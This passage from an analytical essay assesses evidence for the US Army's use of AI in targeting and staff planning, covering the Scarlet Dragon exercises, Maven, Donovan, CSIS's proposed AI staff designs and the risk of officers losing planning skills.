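By 2026 the corps was holding three events a year and had moved on to other problems. In round 26-1, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it while receiving target data through Maven. Round 26.3, held on 8–17 September, focused on detecting drones, including swarms, at company, battalion and brigade level (Defense Daily, *Scarlet Dragon 26.3*). Col. Rob Kinney, the corps's chief of fires, said it was working with vendors to fill gaps in both technology and procedures (Defense Daily, *Col. Rob Kinney, Chief of Fires, XVIII Airborne Corps, Discusses Scarlet Dragon*).

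Contact with suppliers has continued, but the changing tasks make progress hard to measure. A corps may be improving without showing it because its problems keep getting harder, or may appear to improve only because it keeps switching to different problems. Evaluators would have to repeat some of the old problems in every round to tell the difference. The corps also plans only two Scarlet Dragon events in 2027, which would give soldiers fewer chances to test each repair in a large exercise.

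### Twenty people or two thousand

C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that, after years of adjustments, the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute. Probasco makes the better-known claim that the corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the Iraq War, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one.

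Probasco doesn't explain how anyone measured performance or counted the people. The two counts may also cover different groups, since the 20 worked inside the cell and the 2,000 may include people who supported it from outside. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 did work that the software has taken over, and that the 20 depend on 60 engineers and analysts elsewhere. The software would then have reduced the staff needed for that work from 200 to 80, or by 60 percent instead of 99. That would still be a large gain, but it wouldn't justify cutting a headquarters by 99 percent.

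Later writers have repeated the claim without measuring it again. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, draws on four years of watching the corps's experiments, but he cites Probasco for the saving in people, as do Wilcox and Pfaff (2025). The three works therefore provide only one source for the number. Wilcox and Pfaff add that the Army had not changed its doctrine, or the fire support staffs of other corps, to reflect the saving.

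Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make one decision every 72 seconds. The officers at Leavenworth had about as long for the lower-stakes task of checking an AI umpire's ruling.

### Why nobody repaired Donovan

In late May 2025, the US Army War College found faults in Donovan, such as guessed movement times. More than six months later, in December, Wilcox and Pfaff reported that Donovan's performance had not improved. The corps could complete two of its 90-day cycles in that time.

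The licences came through the Global Information Dominance Experiment, a Pentagon programme that paid for the use of Donovan but gave the government no way to fund further development. The college could therefore report faults in detail but could not order repairs. Meanwhile, vendors at a Pentagon conference that September said it was hard to get useful feedback from operational units. The college has since looked for other ways to pay for development, including cooperative research agreements and a federal programme for small businesses.

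Scarlet Dragon had more flexible funding. About 70 percent of it came through an Army Research Laboratory arrangement that let the corps set and change goals and let ECS Federal quickly hire companies to meet them. The contracts allowed the project's shift from intelligence analysis to artillery.

The comparison is imperfect because Maven had senior generals' backing, at least 21 companies and several years of work, and it did a different job. Still, the contract probably explains why Donovan had no calculator.

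Other headquarters may also struggle to copy what the corps did. Some companies worked on Maven before they had a contract, or at a loss, because they cared about the mission or wanted to test their products. Smaller firms can't always afford that. A headquarters that depends on a supplier's engineers also has to consider what happens if the engineers can't reach it or the supplier loses interest.

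### Learning from a plan that failed

A fault can't be repaired until someone identifies it, even under a generous contract. If software labels a truck as a tank, a soldier can look at the image and correct the label. But if the brigade at the river loses its forward battalion, the cause might be the plan, the way units carried it out, or bad luck. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Past results are therefore a weaker guide for AI that writes plans than for AI that recognises vehicles, and the quick repairs made at Scarlet Dragon may not be possible for staff planning tools.

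Pfaff proposes judging the people, data and software together. Evaluators would ask whether together they make the battlefield easier to understand, help the staff form plausible explanations, and improve decisions over time through feedback. He thinks the side that adapts faster has the advantage, and that this need not be the side that decides faster. That seems right, so an eight-second planning time is less impressive on its own.

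Although he has written with one of the critics of algorithmic command, he also disagrees with them about abduction, which he considers AI particularly useful for supporting. In his example, software detects that some armoured vehicles are too spread out to be defending and too irregularly placed to be attacking. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, then have the software search for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation. The soldiers come up with the explanations, so the example doesn't refute the claim that models can't do so.

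Some of the available numbers measure how much the network grew, not the quality of decisions made with it. In the Ivy Sting exercises, which test the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, the network grew from one firing system paired with one command node to three systems and six nodes. The added connections let both accurate and false reports travel further.

An exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College shows what useful feedback would have to include. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell 2026) describes a student group that had no intelligence officer and used the language model Claude to help judge which of five plans the enemy was following. The students entered 40 reports as they arrived, and Claude kept a running assessment. By the end, it gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 percent and another 30 to 35 percent. The students thought Claude had given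 too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the plan it rated less likely. They did not change its assessment because they wanted to see whether later reports would settle the matter.

Noll and McConnell say that arguing with Claude deepened the students' understanding, which is plausible. But they don't say which plan the enemy was following, so a reader can't tell whether Claude or the students had the better judgment, and a developer wouldn't know whether there was anything to fix.

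### Three designs for an AI staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) want to rebuild the headquarters around AI instead of adding AI to the present one. Their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, argues that the staff system inherited from Napoleon's time is too large and slow. It proposes three replacements, each combining AI agents with fewer officers.

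The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections, such as intelligence and supply, and gives each its own agent. At the river, the intelligence agent would predict the enemy's routes and pass them to the artillery agent, which would check the ammunition and propose targets. Officers would review their output. Jensen and Strohmeyer say this design could be brittle if the links between agents break.

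In the Relational Staff, teams of agents compete. The commander might tell one team to develop the forward course of action and another the near-bank course of action, then choose between them. This design depends heavily on the commander, who has to know what to ask. An enemy would therefore have good reason to kill, blackmail or deceive the commander.

The Adaptive Staff would keep revising its plan. Officers and a planning agent would write the first version, and operations agents would adjust it as reports came in about supplies, losses and the enemy. If a bridge fell, the staff would receive new options without starting another planning cycle, but a false report that it had fallen would also trigger new options. Agents could also slow planning by waiting for one more update.

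To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded Donovan with more than 200 texts on sociology, military history, and US and Chinese doctrine. They then had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assess each design against three Chinese campaigns. Officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each, but the scores below came from the models.

| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
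|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Average of the three | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Overall score as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff scored highest for the blockade and the firepower strike, a campaign of precision attacks on command posts, supply hubs and other valuable targets. The Relational Staff scored highest for the landing, even though one of the study's headline findings is "Adaptive wins". The Adaptive Staff's published overall score is 0.16 higher than the average of its three campaign scores, while the other two designs' overall scores equal their averages. If its average were used instead, the Adaptive Staff would still come first, but its lead over the Relational Staff would shrink from 0.49 to 0.33.

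A bigger problem is that the scores come from models that only read descriptions. No staff worked in any of these arrangements, and no one jammed a network or planted a false report. One description was of a staff that constantly adjusts to disruption, and the campaigns came from a doctrine of disrupting the enemy's command, so that staff was almost guaranteed a high mark.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report statistically significant differences between the designs, based on 90 scores for each. But those scores came from only three models answering the same prompts repeatedly. Repetition gives a clearer picture of how the models rate the designs, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right. The scoring also left out the existing staff system, so it can't support the study's finding that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than the larger organisations they would replace.

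Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative. They recommend several years of wargames in which competing staff designs face the same threats, with evaluators from outside the military. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen also calls for stress tests under cyber and electronic attack. Those tests would provide the first real evidence on whether any of the three designs is brittle. Someone other than the study's backers should run them. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells Donovan.

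### Machines for the fuel tables, officers for the plan

Barry and Wilcox would divide the work differently. In their Modern War Institute article, they call a team a "centaur" when a person directs the machine and a "minotaur" when the machine directs the person. They fear that a headquarters under pressure will drift from centaur to minotaur without anyone deciding to make the change.

Their recommendations depend on the level of war. At the strategic level, people would work with hybrid systems that combine generative AI with rule-based software, and leaders would have to prevent any drift. They see the greatest risk at corps and divisions, where planners must respond to the current battle while thinking well ahead. Intelligence and fires sections at that level could use deterministic AI, which gives repeatable output, to analyse terrain and targets and develop basic COAs for the next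 24 to 48 hours. Small units also need AI to help them understand a fight, although robots still handle broken ground badly.

Barry and Wilcox want logistics tools that calculate travel times, fuel and ammunition. They would keep purely generative COA tools away from supply and planning teams because they expect such tools to suppress unusual ideas. At the river, software would calculate that the reserve needs 63 minutes to reach the bridge, and officers would decide whether to fight on the far bank at all. Jensen and Strohmeyer would have agents propose both COAs. This is the main disagreement between the two camps. A wargame could test it directly by giving some planning teams generative drafts and others only the calculations.

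Parts of both proposals have had something like a trial. At Fort Polk, the brigade's officers developed the COA themselves, as Barry and Wilcox would want, but used generative tools for mission analysis and for drafting the order. Barry and Wilcox say that experienced Army wargamers have validated their deterministic approach, but they give no figures. They also accept that the Army needs more experiments on how to check such tools' output at corps and division level. Repeatable output can still be wrong if the map behind it is out of date.

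Noll and McConnell are working on something closer to the CSIS designs. In their prototype, one copy of Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight specialist agents in fields such as intelligence, fires and supply. Its instructions require it to have the supply agent check whether each COA is feasible, a check that might have caught the flaw in the War College's Pacific game. They present the prototype as future development and report no results from it. None of these studies tests the larger claims that an AI-based staff of any design outperforms the present one, or that the right division of labour changes with the level of war.

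### Planning after the tools stop

A smaller staff has to plan by itself when its software fails, and Barry and Wilcox warn that officers who seldom write a plan by hand may lose the ability to do so. The survey of knowledge workers they rely on didn't test whether this happens. War on the Rocks adds that a staff may be unable to explain its own conclusions if it automates too much of its analysis.

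These are good reasons to worry, but neither is a measurement of a staff's performance. The accounts of Scarlet Dragon and Fort Polk also don't compare how well the same staff planned by hand before and after months of using AI.

Such a comparison needs care, because losing a tool slows people down even if they have lost no skill. For example, a hypothetical staff takes 36 hours to write an order before it gets AI and 23 hours with it. A year later the tools fail, and the staff takes 44 hours. That is 21 hours slower than the day before, but only the eight hours beyond the original 36 could be due to lost skill. Those eight hours might also have another cause, such as experienced planners leaving for new posts. To find out, evaluators would need to compare the staff with a similar one that had kept planning by hand over the same year.

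New officers pose a separate problem, because those who have only ever edited a machine's draft never learned to plan themselves. Officers who learned to plan before these tools arrived can probably recover the skill with practice, and before-and-after tests of that group would miss the problem among new officers entirely.

Some units have partly practised working without their tools. Colonel Bell's infantry did live-fire exercises without digital systems before using those systems, and Army planners at Vicenza discussed what they would do if Maven went offline. The operators who switched off failing algorithms at Fort Bragg presumably had to find targets another way. None of these was the full rehearsal of staff planning without AI that the Fort Polk planners recommended.

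A rehearsal needn't take many resources. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three orders in one rotation, and a staff in its position could write one of the three by hand. The opposing force should choose which one without warning, so the staff can't prepare. Outside evaluators would time the work and count the tasks missing from that order. If that count rose from one exercise to the next while the AI-assisted orders kept getting better, the headquarters would be growing more brittle, but its ordinary results wouldn't show it.
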